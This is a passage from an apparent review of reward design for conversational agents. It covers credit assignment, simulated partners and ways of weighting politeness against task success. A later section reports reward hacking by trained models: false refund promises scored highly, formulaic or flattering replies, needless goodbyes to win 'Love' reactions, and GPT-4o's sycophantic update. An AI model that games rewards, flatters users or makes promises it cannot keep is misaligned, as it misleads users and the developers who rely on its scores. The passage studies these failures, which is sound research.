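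Giving every turn equal credit was the best option Qian and colleagues tested and the worst in Sotopia-RL, but the two experiments used it differently. Qian and colleagues compared whole attempts at the same task. Yu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the final score from each message, then used it to compare possible next messages. Such a model probably learns how well the conversation is going and barely distinguishes between possible next messages. Qian and colleagues also tested only simple formulas for assigning credit to turns, not a judge that scores each turn after seeing how the conversation ended.

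Equal credit can work because the credit for what the attempts have in common tends to cancel out. Suppose a GRPO group contains only conversations B (courteous and quick) and C, and a turn penalty gives B a score of +1 and C a score of −1. Both contain an apology and a first request for the order number. B's score makes these more likely, and C's makes them less likely. The repeated requests occur only in C, so training makes them less likely.

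A score for the whole conversation is therefore probably enough for a short refund conversation, if the agent makes many attempts and they differ in quality. In a long conversation, the attempts may have little in common after the first few turns, or they may all fail. Zhao and colleagues' results loosely fit this pattern. Giving credit for customers' reactions helped most in phone support, where the agent and customer must work through a problem together, and made the smaller model worse on the original shop tasks.

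### What each method needs from the simulated partner

CollabLLM depends heavily on its simulator, which must predict how a user would react to replies that no user has seen. If the simulated user answers every question patiently, questions will look more valuable than they are. SAVOIR needs a partner that can sensibly continue conversations with missing messages, and its agent learns what works on that partner. The agent's goal score was 6.64 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 10.7% lower against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% lower against Gemini 3 Pro.

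Sotopia-RL doesn't simulate extra conversations to assign credit to each message. But its hindsight scores come from conversations between GPT models, so a message gets credit for working on a GPT model, and a person may respond differently.

InfoPO needs a partner that gives true, relevant answers and does its own part of the task. When Kong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the τ²-bench user, the same trained agent's average score rose from 0.173 to 0.215, a bigger difference than InfoPO's lead over the best other training method on that test.

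In UserRL, the simulated user's replies were often just "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". When Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people in the game of guessing what the user has in mind, the smaller model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. People treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, such as that an event was in the past "but not that far", though a customer seeking a refund may be less helpful.

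## Combining the interaction scores with task success

Training needs a single number, so a developer has to combine the scores for success, politeness and length. A weighted sum adds the scores, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A gate counts the interaction scores only if the agent completed the task. With a constraint, training maximizes one score while keeping another within a limit, such as a success rate of at least 90%.

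### Weights from users' ratings

In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed a way to choose the weights when adding task success and interaction scores together. Their example compares two telephone agents that give train times. A careful agent checks each detail with a separate question, such as "Do you want to leave from Trento?" A quicker agent includes its guess in the next question, and the caller has to object if it is wrong. In sample calls about the same journey, the careful agent's call takes 23 utterances and the quicker agent's takes 10. In invented results, the careful agent gets 79.5% of the details right and the quicker one 59%. To say which agent is better, someone has to decide how many extra utterances a correct detail is worth.

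PARADISE combines the measures like this:

performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ is task success, corrected for the details an agent would get right by chance. In the example, an agent would get 7.9% of the details right by chance, so the careful agent's κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or 0.777, and the quicker agent's is 0.555. The costs c₁, c₂, … might be the number of utterances, the time taken or the number of corrections. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, because seconds and corrections have no common unit.

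Researchers set the weights by recording conversations, asking the users how satisfied they were, and using linear regression to find the values that best predict their answers. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* did this for TOOT, another system for train times. The best predictors of satisfaction were speech recognition accuracy, task success and elapsed time. Success had a weight of 0.33 and time a weight of −0.14, so an increase of one standard deviation in success offset an increase of more than two standard deviations in time.

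In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) then used a function fitted this way as a reward. ELVIS, a telephone system for email, used 219 calls with people to learn when to take the initiative and how to read out and summarize messages. Walker tested the learned strategy on 18 more calls.

With this method, the developer doesn't have to guess how much users mind a repeated question. But the weights describe an average user. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE can't distinguish between groups of users, so a caller in a hurry gets the same weights as one who needs every step explained. The method also doesn't check whether users have good reason to be satisfied, so enough happy ratings from customers like the one in late-delivery conversation D (warm, no refund) would raise the weight on warmth.

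### Weights chosen by hand

Developers can also pick the weights by hand. In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a small banking agent against another language model, which played the customer and learned to mislead the agent. The agent gets 0.5 points for a correctly formatted message, 1 for the right tool and 1 for ending the call after completing every step. It loses 3 points for a message that a program can't read, 1.2 for skipping the identity check and 1.8 for never using the tool the customer needs. A model judge adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the whole conversation.

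Narayanan and colleagues chose these values from early training runs and didn't test alternatives. On 12 test scenarios, the agent's choice of tool improved from 75% to 100% correct. But a third of the conversations still failed, now because of mistakes in procedure or poor conversation. A larger weight on the judge's score might have helped, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The four late-delivery conversations show how much can depend on one weight. Suppose the reward is

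R = success + w × politeness − 0.05 × turns

| Politeness weight (w) | A (curt) | B (courteous and quick) | C (courteous but repetitive) | D (warm, no refund) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 9.80 | 9.40 | 9.85 |

At w = 1, B ranks first and D last, which seems right. Their GRPO scores are −0.65 for A, +1.50 for B, +0.27 for C and −1.12 for D, so training discourages the curt refund (A), but less than the false promise (D). When w exceeds about 1.19, D overtakes A, and the agent gets a higher reward for a warm false promise than for a curt refund. Above 9.5, D also overtakes B.

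If two conversations are equally long, a failed one can score higher than a successful one only when the politeness weight w times the difference in their politeness ratings is greater than 1. The judge's ratings run from 0 to 1, so this can't happen if w is below 1.

Even a low weight can result in some customers not getting their refunds, because training maximises the average reward over many conversations. With w = 0.5, an agent that raises its average politeness from 0.7 to 0.9 gains 0.1 points, the same as from a 10-percentage-point increase in success. If the extra courtesies made it forget the refund in 5 more conversations out of 100, its average reward would still rise by 0.05 points, so training would reinforce the courtesies.

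### Counting politeness only after success

A gate multiplies the politeness score by success:

R = success × (1 + w × politeness) − 0.05 × turns

A, B and C keep the rewards they had under the sum, while D gets −0.15 however large w is. Failure also lowers the reward more with the gate, because an agent that forgets the refund loses its credit for politeness as well. For an agent that starts with a 90% success rate, the same rise in politeness now offsets a drop in success of only about 6 percentage points instead of 10.

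The drawback is that the agent gets no reward for courtesy when it fails or has to refuse. Suppose another customer wants a refund for a dinner that arrived on time, and the company's rules don't allow one. If success means issuing a refund, a kind explanation in four turns gets −0.20 and a brusque "No" in two turns gets −0.10. Training would then favour brusque refusals, even though the customers being refused are the ones who most need tact.

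Developers can avoid this by counting a correct refusal as a success, as τ-bench effectively does when the correct final database is unchanged. But the agent will still fail at some tasks, perhaps because the refund system is down or the task is too hard. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, their rewards differ only in the turn penalty, so the agent learns to fail in fewer turns.

### A sum and a gate compared

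Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, trained dialogue systems with both kinds of reward. They combined success with Interaction Quality (IQ), the 1-to-5 score for how well a spoken dialogue is going:

sum: R = 20s × success + 5(1 − s)(IQ − 1) − turns

gate: R = success × [20s + 5(1 − s)(IQ − 1)] − turns

Here s is the share of the weight that goes to success. At s = 0.5, the weighted sum is the same for the best possible failed conversation and the worst possible successful one of the same length.

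The systems recommended restaurants in Cambridge to simulated users, who were fairly uncooperative and whom the system misunderstood 15% of the time. For each reward, Ultes and Maier trained five systems on 3,000 conversations each. Every system learned to work with any value of s, so the researchers could change the weights without retraining it. They tested each value with 200 conversations per system:

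| Weight on success (s) | Success: sum | Success: gate | Estimated IQ: sum | Estimated IQ: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 80% | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 85% | 2.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 88% | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| 0.8 | 89% | 86% | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 90% | 87% | 1.96 | 2.31 |

Ultes and Maier chose a weight of 0.6 as the best compromise. With the sum, using this blend instead of success alone reduced the success rate by 2 points and raised IQ by 0.38. The gate gave higher IQ at every weight, and they suspect this is because failed conversations only add noise to the IQ reward.

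In the last row of the table, all the weight is on success and the two formulas are identical, yet the results still differ by 3 points of success and 0.35 points of IQ. The gate's IQ lead at a weight of 0.6 is only 0.20, so it could easily have another cause, such as chance or the way each system learned all the weightings together. The average IQ of the five gated systems at that weight also varied, from 2.2 to 2.9.

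The researchers then tested the gated systems on 252 prepared situations. When IQ had more weight, the systems more often confirmed a detail they had already heard, whereas more weight on success often led them to ask for a new one. So rewarding smoothness didn't discourage checking in this test. No real users took part, however, and the same estimator supplied the IQ reward and measured the result.

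### How GRPO can cancel a weight

GRPO can cancel whatever weight a developer gives the interaction scores. Suppose four attempts at a task all succeed in the same number of turns, and the judge rates their politeness at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their GRPO scores are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the developer reduces the weight w from 1 to 0.01, the differences between the rewards become a hundred times smaller. The standard deviation that GRPO divides them by shrinks by the same factor, so the GRPO scores don't change.

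If two of the attempts had failed, a weight of 0.01 would have made politeness almost irrelevant, and the scores would have been close to +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. A developer might pick a tiny weight so that politeness only breaks ties, but when every attempt in a group succeeds, differences in politeness affect training as strongly as differences in success do in a mixed group. As the agent improves, more groups consist entirely of successes, so politeness has a growing influence on training even though w stays the same.

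Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates small differences. Ratings of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 produce the same four scores as before, although a judge might easily rank these replies differently on another day.

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. The scores in the first example then run from −0.15w to +0.15w, so they again depend on both the weight and the size of the differences.

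Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward separately within the group and applying the weights afterwards:

A = w₁ × A_success + w₂ × A_politeness

They then rescale these totals across the whole training batch, which contains many groups. When all four attempts succeed, A_success is zero and the politeness scores run from −1.34w₂ to +1.34w₂. If w₂ is small, these scores therefore stay small compared with those from groups in which some attempts fail. Kong and colleagues also normalize InfoPO's two rewards separately.

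Liu and colleagues developed GDPO mainly to fix a related fault. When GRPO compares two attempts on the sum of two yes-or-no rewards, it gives them the same pair of scores whether the better attempt does better on both rewards or on only one. GDPO makes the gap between their scores twice as large when the better attempt does better on both.

They tested the methods on tool calling, with one reward for making the right call and another for the right format. These are averages over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

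| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO on both measures. Leaving out the division is the simplest remedy, but it failed completely on format, so it is risky, at least for this pair of rewards.

GDPO still exaggerates small differences in a judge's ratings, because it divides the politeness scores by their own standard deviation. It can also change which conversation scores higher. If success and politeness have equal weights and there is no turn penalty, an ordinary sum gives A 1.2 points and D 1.0. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives A −1.14 and D −0.95, so D, the warm failure, now scores higher than A, the curt success. This happens because A is so much less polite than the other three that its curtness lowers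 its score about as much as D's failure lowers D's.

### When one reward is easier than the other

Liu and colleagues also found that lowering a weight can have little effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The length reward was much easier to earn than the reward for correctness. In a similar run with a smaller model, accuracy fell at first while the model learned to be brief.

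Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. This gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original model's 85.6%. With the same gate, ordinary GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long.

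Politeness is probably also an easy reward to earn, since a language model can write "I'm so sorry" long before it can reliably apply a refund policy. If so, adjusting its weight may be just as frustrating, and it may be better to use a gate that rewards politeness only when the task succeeds, even though courtesy in failed conversations would then go unrewarded. These experiments involved no conversation, though, so this is only an analogy.

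### A limit on vouchers

A manager may find it hard to say how many points a voucher should cost, but easy to say that no more than 30% of complaints should end with one. Gao and colleagues at Meituan used a constraint of this kind to train their agent for food-delivery complaints. Their method, InteractCS-RL, gives each of the agent's turns the reward

R = satisfaction + turn score − λ × voucher

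Satisfaction is the simulated customer's score at the end of the conversation, and the voucher term is 1 if the agent issues a voucher in that turn and 0 otherwise. The method then normalizes these rewards as GRPO does, but over individual turns.

The turn score combines the model judge's marks, from 0 to 1, on several principles. One is whether the reply suits the customer's temperament. With a hostile customer, for example, the agent should calm things down quickly and refuse unreasonable demands firmly. Other principles concern the stage of the conversation, the general quality of the reply and the company's rules. A reply gets 0 for general quality if it has three or more sentences or makes a promise the agent can't keep. It gets 0 for company rules if it offers a voucher before the agent has found out what went wrong.

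The penalty λ starts at 0 and changes during training. After each batch, the method calculates the error, e, which is the share of conversations with a voucher minus the limit of 0.30. It then updates the penalty:

λ ← λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of errors so far) + K_D × (change in e)

The three K values are settings, and λ stays between 0 and 5. If 40% of conversations end with a voucher, e is 0.10 and the first term raises the penalty. The second term corrects an overshoot that persists, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers call this a PID controller and use it in devices such as thermostats. In a run with a stricter limit of 20%, the agent started issuing more vouchers again after about 60 training steps, and the penalty rose sharply until the rate came back down.

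This kind of constraint is therefore a weighted sum whose weight keeps changing until the agent meets the limit. A developer could use the same method to keep the success rate above a minimum while raising politeness. But such limits apply to averages, so even a 90% minimum would allow one conversation in ten to end like D.

### Results in food delivery

Gao and colleagues tested the agents with 80 simulated customers, three times over. These are the results for the harder of two groups of customers, most of whom insisted on a full refund:

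| Agent | Satisfaction (1–5) | Communication (out of 28) | Logic (out of 12) | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 25.29 | 10.59 | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.96 | 26.67 | 10.68 | 76.7% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 25.12 | 10.00 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 1.88 | 22.89 | 8.92 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, imitating good conversations | 2.15 | 24.63 | 10.11 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 26.12 | 10.07 | 30.8% |
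| Qwen2.5-14B, InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.43 | 11.34 | 27.5% |

The larger trained agent had the highest scores for satisfaction, communication and logic while issuing the fewest vouchers, so its high scores weren't simply the result of giving out vouchers. LongCat-Flash, Meituan's own large model, gave a voucher to almost every customer and still scored only 2.18. The voucher comparison is a little unfair to the untrained models, because the printed instructions include controlling costs but not the 30% limit. The smaller trained agent also exceeded the limit, especially with easier customers, for whom its voucher rate was 34.6%.

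The paper also reports that both trained agents "finished" 100% of their conversations, compared with 83.8% for GPT-4.1. This rate measures whether the agent used the required output format and followed fixed rules, such as issuing no more than one voucher, not whether it resolved the complaint.

Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the reward for the smaller model:

| Reward | Satisfaction | Vouchers |
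|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.74 | 30.8% |
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed voucher penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Turn scores alone | 2.42 | 41.2% |

The fixed penalty made the agent offer too few vouchers, although a different fixed value might have worked as well as the one the controller adjusts. The controller's main advantage is that it finds a suitable value by itself. A simpler way of adjusting the penalty left the voucher rate at 34.5%.

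The agent rewarded only on turn scores had a slightly higher logic score than the one given the full reward (10.21 against 10.07), but its customers were less satisfied. An agent can evidently converse well and still leave the complaint unresolved. Without the turn scores, the logic score fell to 9.56.

Some of these differences are small. Ordinary GRPO reached 2.67, close to the full method's 2.74. Removing the voucher penalty lowered satisfaction by 0.14, which is odd because an agent with no limit on vouchers should be able to please its customers at least as well. The drop may be partly chance, since the full method's satisfaction score varied by about 0.10 between test runs.

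### Who judged the agent

Only language models rated these conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers in the tests and gave the satisfaction scores, while a model the paper doesn't name scored communication and logic. During training, Qwen2.5-32B played the customer and judged the turns. Changing the customer for the tests was a sensible precaution, but the test criteria overlap heavily with the principles the agent had learned to satisfy.

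The judges also missed false promises. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a customer calls his meal terrible, refuses to send a photo and demands his money back. The agent can't issue refunds, but it tells him, "I will initiate the refund process immediately". The test criteria deduct a point for promising a refund, yet the judge gave the conversation 12 out of 12 for logic. The simulated customer gave it 2 out of 5.

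The training judge made a similar mistake. In one conversation it scored, an agent promises to update the customer once the order leaves the restaurant. The agent can only reply within the current chat, so it can't keep this promise, but the judge gave the agent full marks for general quality. Adding such a score to the reward, with any weight, encourages the agent to make more such promises.

### Results on τ²-bench

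The results on τ²-bench don't depend on a judge's taste, because programs check the outcome. Gao and colleagues tested their agents there without training them on its tasks:

| Qwen2.5-14B | Shop | Airline | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| Imitating good conversations | 43.9% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| InteractCS-RL | 47.4% | 28.0% | 24.6% |

The smaller model also improved in all three areas, from 14.4% to 21.1% in the shop, 14.0% to 24.0% at the airline and 8.8% to 14.9% in phone support. Training on food complaints, with rewards for satisfaction and good conversation, therefore seems to have helped the agents complete quite different tasks. The airline gains are less certain because there were only 50 tasks, and the larger model's lead over imitation amounts to four more successes.

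In one shop task, a customer wanted to return a vacuum cleaner, headphones and a watch but didn't know which order they were in. The InteractCS-RL agent looked through all five of his orders before answering and returned all three items. The agent trained by imitation checked one order at a time, asking whether to continue after each. When it reached the right order, it didn't recognize the vacuum cleaner as the "cleaner" he had asked about, and he gave up on returning it. The first conversation was better on both interaction and task success, so any weighting of the two would have favored it. But Gao and colleagues didn't test an agent trained by reinforcement learning on task success alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the interaction rewards.

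## How agents game these rewards

Gao and colleagues' training judge at Meituan gave full marks to a promise that the agent couldn't keep. An agent can learn to make such promises without intending to deceive, because training reinforces behavior that scores highly even when the score is wrong.

An agent can game an interaction reward by meeting the letter of a measure, by playing to a judge's tastes, or by pleasing the customer at her own expense. These invented examples continue the late-delivery case:

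| Route | What the agent does | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the letter of the measure | It drops a complicated refund after one turn | Each further turn costs a point |
| Playing to the judge | It opens every reply with "Thank you so much for your patience!" | The judge scores courteous phrases highly |
| Pleasing the customer | It says the money will arrive tonight, when it takes five days | She rates the chat before she finds out |

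A developer can rewrite a bad measure or replace a judge that is easily fooled, but it is harder to reject a customer's own report that she is happy.

### Saving turns by cutting corners

A bonus for speed can teach an agent to take shortcuts. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compares four rewards for an agent that carries out multi-step tasks on a Linux computer without talking to a user. The first rewards only success, and the second also penalizes time taken. The third and fourth are the same two rewards with an added bonus for finishing in few rounds.

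The bonus made the agent faster. At its best, an agent with the bonus solved 80% of tasks within five rounds, compared with 67% for an agent penalized for time. But after 1,000 training steps, adding the bonus to the basic reward had lowered success on new tasks from 83% to 75%, and adding it to the time penalty had lowered success from 87% to 79%. Success on the training tasks stayed high, so the agents had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only on those tasks. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so either gap alone could be due to chance.

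An agent with a partner can also save time by not talking. *CollabBench* (2026) trains agents to play cooperative games with simulated people of varied personalities. In one game, two players search a house for items such as pudding and juice and bring them to the coffee table. An agent rewarded only for efficiency needed fewer steps after training, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. In a small study, people who played with this agent called it efficient but cold. This behavior counts as gaming the reward only if the developer had hoped that fewer steps would mean better teamwork.

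One remedy is to reward speed only when the result is right. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) multiplies a score of 0 or 1 for the answer by a factor that shrinks as the agent uses up its five turns, but never falls below 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing, however fast it is. But if an immediate answer earns almost full credit, the agent still has an incentive to guess early, because a guess with a 35% chance of being right is worth more than an answer on the last turn that is certain to be right.

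### Stock replies and excessive politeness

Researchers knew before the current generation of agents that a good judge of ordinary replies can be a poor reward. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, took several programs for scoring dialogue, all of which had agreed reasonably well with human ratings. They used each one as the only reward for BlenderBot, a chatbot. The chatbot usually ended up copying what the other person had said, giving the same reply to everything, or filling a fixed template with words from the conversation. These are some of the results:

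| Scoring program | Type of conversation | What the chatbot learned to say | Its score | Score of people's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | Everyday | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| BlenderLM | Emotional | "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" | 0.333 | 0.264 |
| USR Retrieval | Emotional | Parts of the conversation so far | 0.994 | 0.891 |
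| ATT | Everyday | A jumble of exclamation marks, asterisks and mild swearing | 0.435 | 0.0006 |

The chatbot asked about the car whether or not anyone had mentioned one. These results are close to worst cases, because Deriu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and examined the run with the highest score. But a chatbot can also miss a loophole during training. On everyday conversations, copying the conversation would have scored 9.4 on the full version of USR, but the trained chatbot scored 7.1, less than the 7.9 that people scored.

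Using language models as judges has not solved the problem. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small Qwen model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A judge compared each attempt with what the person had said and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. Its criteria did not mention courtesy.

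The total score rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that replied at once and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Two people then compared 100 of each model's lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time, but never preferred a line from either model trained on the judge's scores.

Both models learned to write far too much. They reaffirmed what the other person had said, asked needless questions and sometimes offered several alternative replies in brackets. The model that reasoned before replying was also excessively polite. Politeness probably raised the reward because a long, accommodating reply is more likely to contain whatever the person actually said, and the judge deducted little for the rest. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, the model learned other ways to game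 the reward.

The researchers kept meaning and completeness as criteria because, on 50 examples, Claude Opus 4.5's scores for them correlated with people's scores at more than 0.5. They dropped intention and style because the correlations were only about 0.35. The small judge used for training, a much weaker model, also agreed fairly well with Claude. But these checks used ordinary replies, unlike the ones that training produced.

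### A habit that one reply can't reveal

Smoothness is easy to game when a judge scores one reply at a time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers tracked real quality with MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations.

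The reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Many also asked several questions at once or ended by offering the patient two options. The MindEval score fell most in the part that covers natural language free of repeated phrases and formulas.

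A single "Okay" does no harm, and a psychologist might well prefer a reply that starts with it. But the earlier replies in each training conversation came from a collection of examples, so the reward model's input never included the agent's repeated use of the word. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the agent talk with a simulated patient for up to four turns, and the reward model scored each reply given the agent's earlier ones. The MindEval score still rose and then fell while the reward climbed. A reward model needs the earlier replies to detect repetition, but it must also have learned to penalize it.

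### Meta's Love reactions

The most detailed account of gaming with real users is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can add to messages. Users add them to only about 0.1% of messages, but Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of a new user's messages that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up reactions.

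They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart, or Love reaction. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the real change in Love reactions, but none of those versions had been trained on hearts.

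Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
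| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, so they don't directly show that users got less help. The 9.7% rise is also quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The version with the largest weight said goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation. When one user sent gibberish several times, the chatbot answered each time with "Bye!" and good wishes. A highly scored reply to a user's greeting began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

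Farewells scored well because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. People were presumably rewarding the conversation, but the reward model scored the farewell itself highly, so the chatbot could get a high score by saying goodbye even when the conversation had not been good.

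But saying "bye" explains little of the 28% rise. If those messages earned hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more positive tone, with more cheerful wording and exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where users may well want that tone.

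They also checked whether the chatbot had simply learned to write more, since reward models often score long replies higher. Length can't explain the extra hearts, because average length rose by 1% with the smaller weight and fell by 2% with the larger one, and the correlation between the reward model's score and length was only 0.10.

The larger weight added roughly 28 hearts per 100,000 messages and roughly 2,080 replies containing "bye". Some of those farewells were surely appropriate. Han and colleagues found no visible gaming with the smaller weight, because the chatbot didn't repeat its goodbyes, but the share of its replies containing "bye" still almost tripled.

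### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

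OpenAI's GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It believes the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

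OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures. Neither account describes a model trained with all the other changes but without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automatic tests before the release found no serious problem, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

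Asking more users would probably not have helped, because someone who enjoys hearing that an impulsive plan is brilliant will rate that answer highly in a test of any size. Upset people may be the easiest to please, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results for warm models suggest they may also be the easiest to mislead.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to stop the release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

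### Are success rewards harder to game?

Agents also game rewards for task success. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an agent that learns to move through an app's screens, with a reward that depended mainly on its last action. Early in training, the agent's output became much shorter while its reward rose sharply, because it had found a loophole instead of learning which buttons to press. *SOPO* (2026) points out a similar danger in training a student model with help from a teacher. If only the last answer counts, the student can submit an empty first answer to get hints.

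A gamed success reward can also do more harm than a gamed politeness score. A customer can ignore excessive apologies, but loses money if the agent reports a refund it never issued. Some interaction rewards, such as those based on the number of turns, are as objective as a database check because flattery doesn't affect the count.

Developers can usually close a loophole in a success check once they have found it. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, reducing the variety of actions available to the agent closed the loophole, and its reward then rose gradually as it learned the task. A reward model has too many loopholes to close one at a time. Baldo and colleagues trained theirs on about 30,000 pairs of replies, then tried to repair it by adding about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the faults they had found. The agent gamed the retrained model as well, mostly in new ways. The two reward models were almost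 equally accurate on ordinary test examples (78.5% and 78.6%), so the usual test did not reveal the loopholes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its choices. Because these other models are imperfect substitutes for the gold model, training an agent on one of them for too long can make the agent worse by the gold model's standard. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the problem persistent, although larger reward models and more data reduced it.

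The important difference seems to be between rewards that a program can check and rewards that need a judgment, whether they concern task success or the conversation. Gandhi and colleagues' judge compared each reply with a known answer, which is closer to testing success than manners, and the model still gamed it. Politeness and much of smoothness need a judgment, so rewards for them are probably easier to game than a reward for a refund that a program can check. However, none of these experiments compares the two kinds of reward on the same task.

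### Small weights, minimums and limits

The simplest defence is to give the interaction reward a small weight. In Meta's experiment, the smaller weight reduced the gaming but did not end it. It avoided the repeated goodbyes and most of the loss in helpfulness, but kept only about a third of the gain in hearts. A small weight may help even less under GRPO, which can cancel the weight when every attempt succeeds.

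Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a different rule that rewards predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The agent would still be rewarded for saying goodbye to someone who is leaving, but not to someone who has just said hello. This rule makes particular sense for their method, which trained on hearts, helpfulness and safety as separate tasks, each with its own prompts.

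*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tests a related idea, maximizing a safety score while keeping average helpfulness above a minimum of −0.647. The new policy met this minimum on test data with a helpfulness score of −0.629, up from the original policy's −0.887, and its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. However, the policy only chose between two existing replies, so it couldn't produce a trick like the needless goodbye. Both scores also came from learned reward models, so an agent that can write any reply might meet such a minimum by gaming the helpfulness model.

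These constraints also have weak theoretical guarantees. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that the usual method of adjusting a penalty during training guarantees only that the limit holds on average, and that developers can't make use of this guarantee by averaging a large model's parameters. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit.

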